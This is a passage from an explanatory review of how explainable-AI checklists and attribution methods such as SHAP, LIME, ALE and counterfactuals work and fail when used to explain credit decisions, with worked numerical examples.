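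It also seems risky to let the model developer decide what people need from an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of 112 clinicians and developers. The developers cared most about whether they could interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted explanations that were medically plausible and took account of the individual patient. Floryn had a related problem with its model, which predicts whether staff will accept a business loan application. The company uses SHAP to show sales officers which features influenced the prediction, so that they can discuss them with applicants. Across their field study, van den Berg and colleagues found that a data scientist could identify the main features with a tool like SHAP but had difficulty explaining them clearly to colleagues.

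*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for both development and clinical evaluation, and divides the work by expertise. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance to the medical task, coherence with medical knowledge, and actionability. For example, a long hospital stay may help a model predict that a patient will deteriorate, but it scores low on actionability because a doctor can't do anything about it. Data scientists assess technical matters such as confidence, consistency and bias. Regulators can use the completed list to review compliance.

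The coherence scale has a serious weakness as a check on fidelity. Suppose a model classifies X-rays partly by a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A faithful explanation would point to the label and score badly with clinicians, while a false one pointing to the lungs would score well. The item on correctness doesn't solve this, because its suggested measure for images is how well the highlighted areas match those that experts already consider relevant. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* reports that no validated instrument yet captures both fidelity and clinical relevance. Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional.

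### What a ticked box proves

If the bank ticks "yes" for explaining its decisions, that proves only that somebody gave that answer. A copy of the letter, the kind of document AI Verify's process checks call for, would prove that an explanation exists. To prove anything more, the bank would have to attach its comprehension and fidelity results and name the model version it tested.

Researchers can also overstate what a checklist has established. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction, had practising clinicians compare the model's decision paths with standard protocols and concluded that this satisfied "the CLIX-M requirement for clinical plausibility". The clinicians' review is useful evidence, but CLIX-M has no general pass mark for plausibility. Brankovic and colleagues say the threshold depends on the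 intended use, so readers need to see the ratings.

A ticked box is even less informative if another assessor would have left it empty. Evidence from a related task suggests that such disagreement could be a problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI answers on mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and treated values under 0.40 as poor. For single ratings, every factor was below 0.40, and the factor covering boundaries and ethical disclaimers reached only 0.087. Much of the disagreement was systematic because the experts held different views of what AI should do in this field, so clearer wording would not have removed it.

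Assessors may well agree more often on factual entries, such as whether the source code is available, than on judgments, such as whether a description is "adequate" or an explanation "coherent". Brankovic and colleagues recommend involving several experts because such judgments can differ. The bank should keep each expert's ratings, since an average of 2.5 could mean that everyone gave a middling rating or that half the panel found the explanation incoherent.

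People who know too little about a system also guess at the answers. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, gave participants a one-paragraph description of a possible AI system and had them complete official impact assessments. Some didn't know what information the open questions required, one team made "a lot of assumptions" about the system's use and development, and the legal terms confused a technical participant. The researchers expect similar difficulties with real systems at an early stage of design. These are good reasons to divide the questions among roles, as the Utrecht checklist does, and to allow "not yet known" as an answer.

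### Whether checklists change what teams do

Critics say that checklists reduce ethical judgement to paperwork. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* argues that most AI ethics toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits the change they can bring about. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) object to yes-or-no questions in particular, because they make complex decisions look like simple compliance. A bank, for example, might quickly answer yes to "Do you explain refusals?" without discussing whether the reasons it gives are true.

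Checklists can fail even when the right action is well known. After several airline crashes in the 1980s that involved misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to duplicate other checks. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. General AI checklists are prone to similar misuse. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system and found that several questions about human interaction did not apply, since drivers mainly interact with the car as a whole. A team that skips several irrelevant questions may read the remaining ones less carefully.

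Madaio and colleagues propose designing checklists with the people who will use them. They developed a fairness checklist through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. In the workshops, participants revised the items and marked which would be easy or difficult to carry out. Fairness work at these companies often depended on individuals who cared about it and had no formal process to support them. Participants thought a checklist could give such people more authority, provided it suited the team's existing workflow and had the organisation's backing.

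The researchers see structural engineering as a better model than aviation, because structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including some that nobody could list in advance. Van den Berg and colleagues similarly describe their own list as a set of reminders, "not intended as a list of questions to tick off". Most of its questions are open, such as what kind of information to give to which stakeholders, and cannot be answered with a tick.

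This reply is persuasive about how to write a checklist, but there is little evidence that a well-written one improves AI systems. Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners wanted and expected, not whether teams with a checklist built fairer systems. They also note that there is little research on how well checklists work in structural engineering. Checklists have been studied extensively in medicine, where after early successes, researchers found that results depend heavily on motivation, workflow and hospital culture. One study found that surgical checklists worked better when the people concerned had helped to design and introduce them.

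A bank could easily copy a procedure from aviation, in which the co-pilot reads out each checklist item and the pilot confirms it. A model validator could read out "How reliable are the explanations?" and the developer would have to produce the latest test results before anyone marked the box. A loan officer at the same meeting could bring three recent refusal letters and ask what the applicants were supposed to do next.

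## Software that produces explanations

To tell the validator how reliable the letters are, the developer has to know what the software behind them computes. Most toolkits for tabular data offer the same few methods. SHAP and LIME attribute a single decision to its features, partial dependence and accumulated local effects plots describe the whole model, and counterfactual searches look for changes that would reverse a decision. The results of all these methods depend on their settings, so keeping the defaults is also a choice that affects the explanation.

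### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for the baseline. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change that its switch produces. The change usually depends on the order of switching, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. As a formula, the share of feature i is:

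φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a small model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay from two yes-or-no features, a clean payment record and a high income:

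| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | f(0,0) = 0.2 | f(0,1) = 0.3 |
| Clean record | f(1,0) = 0.5 | f(1,1) = 0.9 |

SHAP can compare an applicant who has a clean record and a high income, (1,1), with the baseline, (0,0). If it switches the record first, the record adds 0.3 and income then adds 0.4. If it switches income first, income adds 0.1 and the record then adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives the record a share of (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45 and income a share of (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. The shares sum to 0.70, the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant (0.9) and the baseline (0.2).

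A clean record alone adds 0.3, and a high income alone adds 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when an applicant has both, and SHAP splits it evenly between the two features. Someone who sees only the two shares can't tell that part of the effect depends on having both.

The baseline (1,0) compares the applicant with people who also pay on time but earn less. The applicant's payment record matches the baseline, so it gets a share of 0, and income gets the whole difference of 0.4. Changing the baseline has changed the main reason, as it did for the refusal under the bank's old formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a similar example and argues that both answers are valid for their own baselines. It sees a failure only if researchers omit the baseline or present one result as definitive.

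Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares and the baseline output add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, that feature's share doesn't fall. This is a good argument for averaging over orders, but the proof takes v as given, so the user or the software still has to choose it.

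For a linear formula, a feature's SHAP value is usually its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The 15, 5 and 4 points that the bank's old formula attributed to late payments, income and debt are SHAP values without their signs.

### Filling in the missing features

To compute v(S), the software needs the model's output when some features are unknown, but most models cannot run with missing values. The software therefore fills them in, often by taking values from many rows of reference data and averaging the model's outputs. Under the interventional convention, the values can come from any row, while under the conditional convention they come only from rows that match the applicant on the known features.

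Suppose another model uses only feature 1 and outputs its value, 0 or 1. Feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1 in the data, and the average output is 0.5. For an applicant with a value of 1 for both features, the model outputs 1, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5.

| Known features | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
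| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two conventions differ in the third row, where feature 2 is known. Knowing feature 2 does not affect the interventional average, because feature 1 can still come from any row of the data. Under the conditional convention, everyone who has a 1 for feature 2 also has a 1 for feature 1, so the output must be 1. Averaging over the two orders gives features 1 and 2 shares of 0.5 and 0 under the interventional convention, and 0.25 each under the conditional one. The conditional convention therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

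*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar case to argue that conditional values can mislead. Others think it is legitimate to credit a feature that the model does not read, because that feature can carry information about the features it does read. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this dispute as a debate over indirect influence.

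*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the other features. Giving it credit would be wrong in a letter about what the model used, but it could help an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses other features as a stand-in for nationality. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary correlation analysis could also reveal such a stand-in.

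They also tested the conventions on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to the average in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the scale they used to measure risk (log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default). Resetting a feature therefore changes the risk by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley value, so the risk was bound to fall fastest with the interventional ranking. The experiment illustrates the definition well but is not independent evidence that such explanations help applicants, who can't change some features, such as their age.

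For a refusal letter, the interventional convention still seems right, because the applicant is asking about the bank's model. However, it mixes values from different people, so the model may have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, a case unlike anything in its training data. The term "SHAP value" does not specify which convention was used. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but then assume that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which yields interventional values.

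### TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP

The formula requires the output for every possible set of features. Two features form four sets, but the 200 inputs of the bank's neural network form 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features unless the software can exploit the model's structure.

TreeSHAP does this for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is about 400,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. TreeSHAP's values have no sampling error, but they depend on how it fills in missing features. The interventional version requires reference data, while the "path-dependent" version estimates conditional averages from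 how the training cases spread across the branches. The two versions can give different values when features are correlated.

KernelSHAP works with any model, including the bank's network. It draws a sample of feature sets, runs the model with the remaining features filled in, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. A set of s features has the weight

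(d − 1) / [ C(d,s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d,s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three weigh 0.25 and sets of two weigh 0.125, so the regression relies most on sets that isolate or remove a single feature. It would be exact if it used every set, but in practice it uses a small fraction of them, and another random seed can give other shares. The method also forces the shares to add up to the right total, so a correct total does not show that the sample was large enough.

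Teams should also check which output the software explains. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) warn that TreeSHAP explains probabilities, not log-odds, for tree classifiers from the common library scikit-learn. If a developer reads the shares as log-odds, their sum won't match the model's log-odds output. Automatically checking the sum against the model's output on the intended scale catches this mistake.

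### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. It has four steps:

1. Generate many altered versions of the case, for example by removing some of the words in a text.
2. Run the model on each version and record the output.
3. Weight each version by how close it is to the original.
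4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

If f is the model, g the linear formula, x the original case and z an altered version, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the two cases and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At a distance of 1, a version has a weight of 0.02 if σ is 0.5 but 0.78 if σ is 2. Which versions count as "near" therefore depends on the chosen σ and the way distance is measured.

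The small repayment model shows how much the kernel width can matter. Suppose LIME samples the four possible cases equally often. With a very wide kernel, all four have about the same weight, and the coefficients for the applicant with (1,1) are 0.45 for the record and 0.25 for income, the same as SHAP's shares against (0,0). With a very narrow kernel, (0,0) has almost no weight, so the formula fits the applicant and the two cases that differ in one feature. The coefficients become 0.6 and 0.4. Each is the amount the model's output would fall if that feature alone changed, and they add up to more than the 0.7 difference between the applicant and (0,0). Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is a version of this regression without LIME's complexity penalty and with the weights fixed so that the result matches Shapley values.

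Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K features. Their software picks them with lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights. If K is 1, the applicant hears only about the payment record. The other main setting is the number of samples. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree ensemble and about ten minutes for an image network.

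In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer could not have told from the accuracy figure alone that the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere.

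For numerical data, a LIME coefficient may be a slope rather than a contribution. To compare it with a SHAP value, Selbæk and Hammer multiply it by the feature's difference from the average. They also found that when the reference LIME software explains a model that predicts a number, it stores two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs, and reading the wrong copy reverses every explanation. They now test their code on a model whose output is known to rise with one feature. The bank could do the same with its old formula, for which the income coefficient should always be positive.

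### Plots of the whole model

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the point for an income of €50,000, the software sets every applicant's income to €50,000, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's outputs. It repeats this for other incomes and joins the points into a curve.

This can involve unrealistic cases. Suppose half the applicants to the small repayment model are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The plot's value is 0.70 for a clean record, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.25 for late payments, the average of 0.2 and 0.3. The outputs 0.5 and 0.3 are for combinations that no applicant in the data has.

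Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most implausible combinations of feature values by changing each applicant's income only slightly. The software divides income into narrow bands, such as €48,000 to €50,000. For each applicant in a band, it subtracts the model's output at the lower edge from its output at the upper edge, keeping the other features unchanged. It then averages these differences within each band and adds up the averages from one band to the next.

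ALE is therefore the safer choice in theory when features correlate, but its curves are hard to interpret when the effect of one feature depends on another. Selbæk and Hammer tested how well the curves from each method could rebuild a model's predictions on 13 real datasets and found no reliable difference. They suspect that ALE's advantage with correlated features and its difficulty with interactions cancel out, although they did not test this separately. Both plots also show averages, so a flat curve can hide the effect of a feature that helps half the applicants and harms the rest.

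### Counterfactual searches

*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) describes DiCE, a widely used library that searches for counterfactuals and returns several varied alternatives with small changes to the input. The user has to define what counts as a small change and which features may change. Without these limits, the search could produce unrealistic advice, such as that an applicant should earn more while paying the same tax.

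Attributions are a poor substitute for a counterfactual search. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.6, and refuses an applicant with late payments and a low income, whose score is 0.2. Compared with the baseline (1,1), the attributions assign 0.45 of the shortfall to the payment record and 0.25 to income, so the refusal letter would list the record first. But a clean record alone would raise the score only to 0.5, and the bank would still refuse. A counterfactual search would find that both features have to change. The bank can check this, like any "what if" answer, by running its current model on the altered case.

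### What the libraries contain and need

The table combines Afful's overview with the feature list in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*.

| Library | Main contents | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and related methods | The model or a way to query it, and usually reference data |
| LIME | Local linear explanations | A way to query the model, and training data for tables |
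| DiCE | Counterfactuals | A trained model, feature types and limits on changes |
| InterpretML | Interpretable models, including explainable boosting machines, and access to SHAP | Training data with outcomes, or an existing model |
| Alibi | Counterfactuals, rules and contrastive examples | A model and, for many methods, training data |
| Captum | Gradient-based attributions | A PyTorch neural network, with access to its internals |
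| AIX360 | IBM's range of explanation methods and metrics | Depends on the method |
| AI Verify Toolkit | Partial dependence, ALE and SHAP for tabular models | A saved model file, datasets and test settings |

A library's required inputs can rule it out early. If the bank buys its credit model as an online service, it can run KernelSHAP or LIME by sending the service altered applications, but it cannot use Captum or give AI Verify a model file. It may also lack the supplier's training data and have to use its own past applicants as the reference.

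Some libraries are better maintained than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026), a benchmark, covers only methods with "stable, well-maintained implementations". These included scikit-learn, InterpretML and PySR, which searches for short mathematical formulas. Researchers were still using SHAP and LIME in September 2026, when Selbæk and Hammer published their study, but this does not guarantee that anyone is fixing bugs. Before adopting a library, a team should check the date of its latest release and test it with the version of the modelling software the team uses.

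Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and give a credit-risk example short enough to copy. In it, they name the model (boosted trees), the output (probability of default), the 14 input columns, the reference data (1,000 training cases), the convention (interventional) and the method (exact TreeSHAP). They also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71. An entry for KernelSHAP or LIME would also need the number of samples and the random seed. Adding the library's version number would let another assessor recompute the reasons in a refusal letter.

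### What an interpretable model costs

A team can avoid most of these choices by using a model that people can read. The options now go well beyond small trees and linear formulas. An explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed, learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values to make a prediction. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the same curves therefore explain the whole model and each individual decision exactly. The bank would still have to choose whom to compare an applicant with, and two hundred curves are a lot to read, but it would not need an explainer to approximate how the model reached a decision.

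Whether this reduces accuracy depends heavily on which models you compare. Many studies use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines averaged an AUC of 0.9188 across 40 datasets, slightly ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two popular kinds of boosted trees. The lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead, but only by about 0.001.

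Selbæk and Hammer found a larger gap. On their 13 real datasets, four types of opaque model averaged an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a model that adds up smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear one. They present this as evidence against Cynthia Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They also rebuilt predictions from SHAP values alone and reached an AUC of 0.895. They conclude that an opaque model with explanations keeps its accuracy while revealing nearly as much as an interpretable model.

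That reply is weaker than it looks, because the opaque models' advantage comes largely from interactions between features, which, as the researchers say, no additive explanation can convey. The bank would be paying for an explainer so that it could use the part of the model that its letters leave out. The interpretable model also predicted slightly better than the SHAP reconstruction, and its explanation is complete. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their figures do not settle questions such as whether people can contest a decision.

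The simplest models are more likely to perform poorly. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. A team that tried only logistic regression on the second dataset would wrongly conclude that no interpretable model could score close to XGBoost.

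Boosted trees are also no longer the strongest competitors. Tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many mostly artificial tables, can predict on a new table without further training. They use its labelled rows as context, much as a chatbot uses examples in a prompt. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten of TabArena, a benchmark with 51 datasets, is now either one of these models or a highly optimised system that automates model building. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their new model beat the recent TabPFN-3 but came only 11th of 99.

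TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a rating of 1883 for the foundation model TabFM and 1483 for a tuned combination of LightGBM models. The 400-point lead means TabFM should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. But Elo counts wins, not their size, so a model always ahead by 0.001 would get the same rating as one always ahead by 0.1. The ratings show that the most accurate models are now opaque, but not how much a bank would lose by not using them.

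*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) provides the best direct comparison, between an explainable boosting machine and the foundation model TabICL in heart-disease screening. The boosting machine scored 0.8430 and TabICL 0.8440, a difference well within the study's preset margin of 0.005. The boosting machine made predictions for 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. At TabICL's speed, an explainer that needs 5,000 model runs would take about a minute per person. TabICL is not the newest foundation model, and this is only one medical task, so a bank shouldn't assume it would get the same result.

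Teams still need to test methods even when broader rankings are available. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and formula search performed best at predicting a number, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, which is what a lender does. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train. The study tested no opaque models, so its results can help a team choose among interpretable models but cannot show how much accuracy, if any, the team would give up by using one.

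*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying models that add up curves, and measuring the gain at each step. The bank could set the smallest worthwhile gain, in euros, before it sees the results. A neural network that prevented 30 more defaults per 10,000 loans, at an average loss of €5,000 each, would save €150,000. The bank could compare that with the cost of running an explainer, testing its letters and dealing with applicants who received the wrong reasons.

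## Where explanation software gives unstable or misleading answers

A bank can install its explainer correctly, record every setting, and still give an applicant the wrong reasons for a decision. The causes range from too few samples, which more computing time fixes, to mathematical limits on what any list of feature shares can convey.

### Different answers from run to run

LIME fits its formula to random variations of a case, so each run uses different data and can return different coefficients. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. KernelSHAP has the same weakness because it samples feature sets.

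Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people several times with different seeds. Each LIME explanation used 5,000 altered cases, and each KernelSHAP explanation used 1,500 feature sets. Between two runs, the rankings of the 12 features had a median correlation of 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features were typically the same in both runs. With samples this large, a letter that names two or three reasons would seldom change, although the order of the lower-ranked features would.

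If the bank fixes the random seed, LIME draws the same altered cases every time and gives the same answer. That helps an auditor reproduce a letter, but the seed is arbitrary and the answer may still describe the model poorly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs around a case. More samples would estimate the coefficients more precisely, but a straight line would still fit a curved model badly.

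Running several seeds and reporting the spread is more informative. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME, SHAP and DiCE depended little on the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look more distinct than they were. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes one that estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. If income and late payments keep swapping ranks over ten runs, the bank should draw more samples or present the two features as equally important.

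Patel also compared run-to-run variation with the effect of a routine change in data preparation, grouping ages into three, five or ten bands before the model received them. The model's AUC fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst, and at most 5.8% of the predictions changed class. Yet the typical change in KernelSHAP's share for age was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the change from one run to the next. The change in LIME's share exceeded its own run-to-run variation in only two of the six groupings. Some of this change is legitimate, since the model received different values for age. The order of the features hardly changed, so a reader who wants only the main reasons could ignore the grouping, but an auditor comparing the size of age's share in two versions of a model would need to account for it.

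### Different answers from different methods

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to Patel, practitioners settled such conflicts with rules of thumb.

More recently, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) found in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP and their own variant of it can disagree about which features matter most. They compared the two methods' top five features on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1 with more weight on the highest ranks. The average score was 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers, 0.37 for census records and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits.

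Two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. In the small repayment model, consider the applicant with a clean record and a high income. LIME with a very narrow kernel ranked the record first, while SHAP ranked income first when the baseline was someone who also paid on time. LIME measured how much the applicant's score would fall if one feature changed, while SHAP divided the applicant's lead in score over the baseline person among the features. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct.

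This defence of the methods is fair, but it leaves the developer with a choice the applicant never sees. A bank that runs both methods and sends the applicant whichever explanation reads better has not explained its decision. The bank should first choose which question to answer, then use the method that answers it and keep the other as a check for bugs. On the old linear formula, the two methods should agree once the bank converts their results to the same units and baseline.

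Explanations can also change when the model changes, even if the explanation method stays the same. *Signal or noise?* studied networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that made the same predictions. Their attributions still differed, and the paper identifies the type of model as the cause. Each explanation may be faithful to its model, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a bank that retrains its model every quarter could refuse the same applicant twice, with the same score, and give a different main reason each time.

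### Applicants who could not exist

Explainers run the model on altered cases to separate the effects of features, and some of these cases are impossible. Patel points out that if a dataset stores occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, LIME can change each column independently and create people with two occupations or none. Averaging the reference data to speed up KernelSHAP can cause a similar problem, because the average of two occupation codes may not be an occupation. Patel avoided both problems by treating occupation as one feature and using 40 real people as the reference, but the software still mixed values from different people.

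*Regional Explanations* (2026) likewise criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring how features depend on each other. A model learns little or nothing about combinations of features that never occur, so its outputs for them are close to arbitrary, but they can still determine the explanation. Suppose again that every real applicant to the small repayment model has either both a clean record and a high income or neither. The model's outputs for the other two combinations, 0.5 and 0.3, never affect a real applicant, but SHAP uses them to calculate its attributions of 0.45 to the record and 0.25 to income. If a second model swaps those two outputs, it still gives every real applicant the same output as the first model does, but SHAP now attributes 0.25 to the record and 0.45 to income.

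More realistic alterations are possible but have drawbacks. When LIME explains an image, it usually hides parts of the picture, which produces images unlike any photograph. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes LILI, which fills the gaps with photorealistic content. The paper compares ten explanations for each of 100 images and scores how well their rankings of the ten most important regions agree, where 1 means complete agreement. LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME-G, an earlier generative variant, 0.723. LILI was therefore slightly less stable than LIME, and this experiment does not show whether its explanations were more faithful. For tabular data, the conditional convention keeps to realistic cases but can credit features that the model never uses.

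Defenders of unrealistic queries can argue that only such queries separate the effects of features that always move together. If no applicant has both a clean record and a low income, the bank's data cannot show which of the two matters. That is a good reason for a developer to run these queries when studying the model, but in a letter to an applicant, the bank would do better to give the two features as a single reason.

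### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Explainers for images often produce a heatmap of the regions that supposedly led to the classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the network should change a great deal. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed. They largely traced the outlines of objects in the picture, which looks convincing whatever the network has learned.

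Other methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and Grad-CAM. The experiment is a reason to reject particular methods, not heatmaps in general. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap of pure noise would also change and so pass. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists.

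That benchmark cannot show whether the heatmaps misdescribed the networks or the networks relied on the wrong parts of the X-rays. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Unifying VXAI* as a general problem with judging explanations by eye. A strange heatmap may come from a faulty explainer or a faulty model, and a plausible one may hide faults in both.

The bank could run the same test on its credit model by randomising the network's weights and generating the letters again. If most of the letters still gave late payments as the reason, that reason would be coming from the reference data or the explainer's settings.

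### What attributions cannot reveal about a model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only the attributions can infer how the model behaves near a case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. The main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and, for neural networks, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

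The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with a wide choice of behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A feature's attribution alone doesn't show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the output. For example, if income is a model's only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output minus the baseline average. If an applicant who earns €40,000 gets an output of 0.5 and the average is 0.6, the attribution is −0.1. At €42,000, one model's output might rise to 0.55 and another's might fall to 0.45, while both could still average 0.6 over the baseline. Both models would give income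 the same attribution at €40,000, even though a raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. A test that uses only the attributions therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than random guessing, meaning its worst-case rate of correct detections never exceeds its worst-case rate of false alarms.

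This is a worst-case result, but the researchers also tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and drew 20 test cases. For individual features, they asked whether increasing the value would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They compared the answers the attributions suggested with the networks' actual outputs after changing the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

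The models in the theorem's proof need only two linear pieces outside the applicant's neighbourhood, so *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem's importance when it argues that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly complex model. The researchers who proved the theorem also proved that, for a family of one-feature polynomials, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* itself reports that attribution can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

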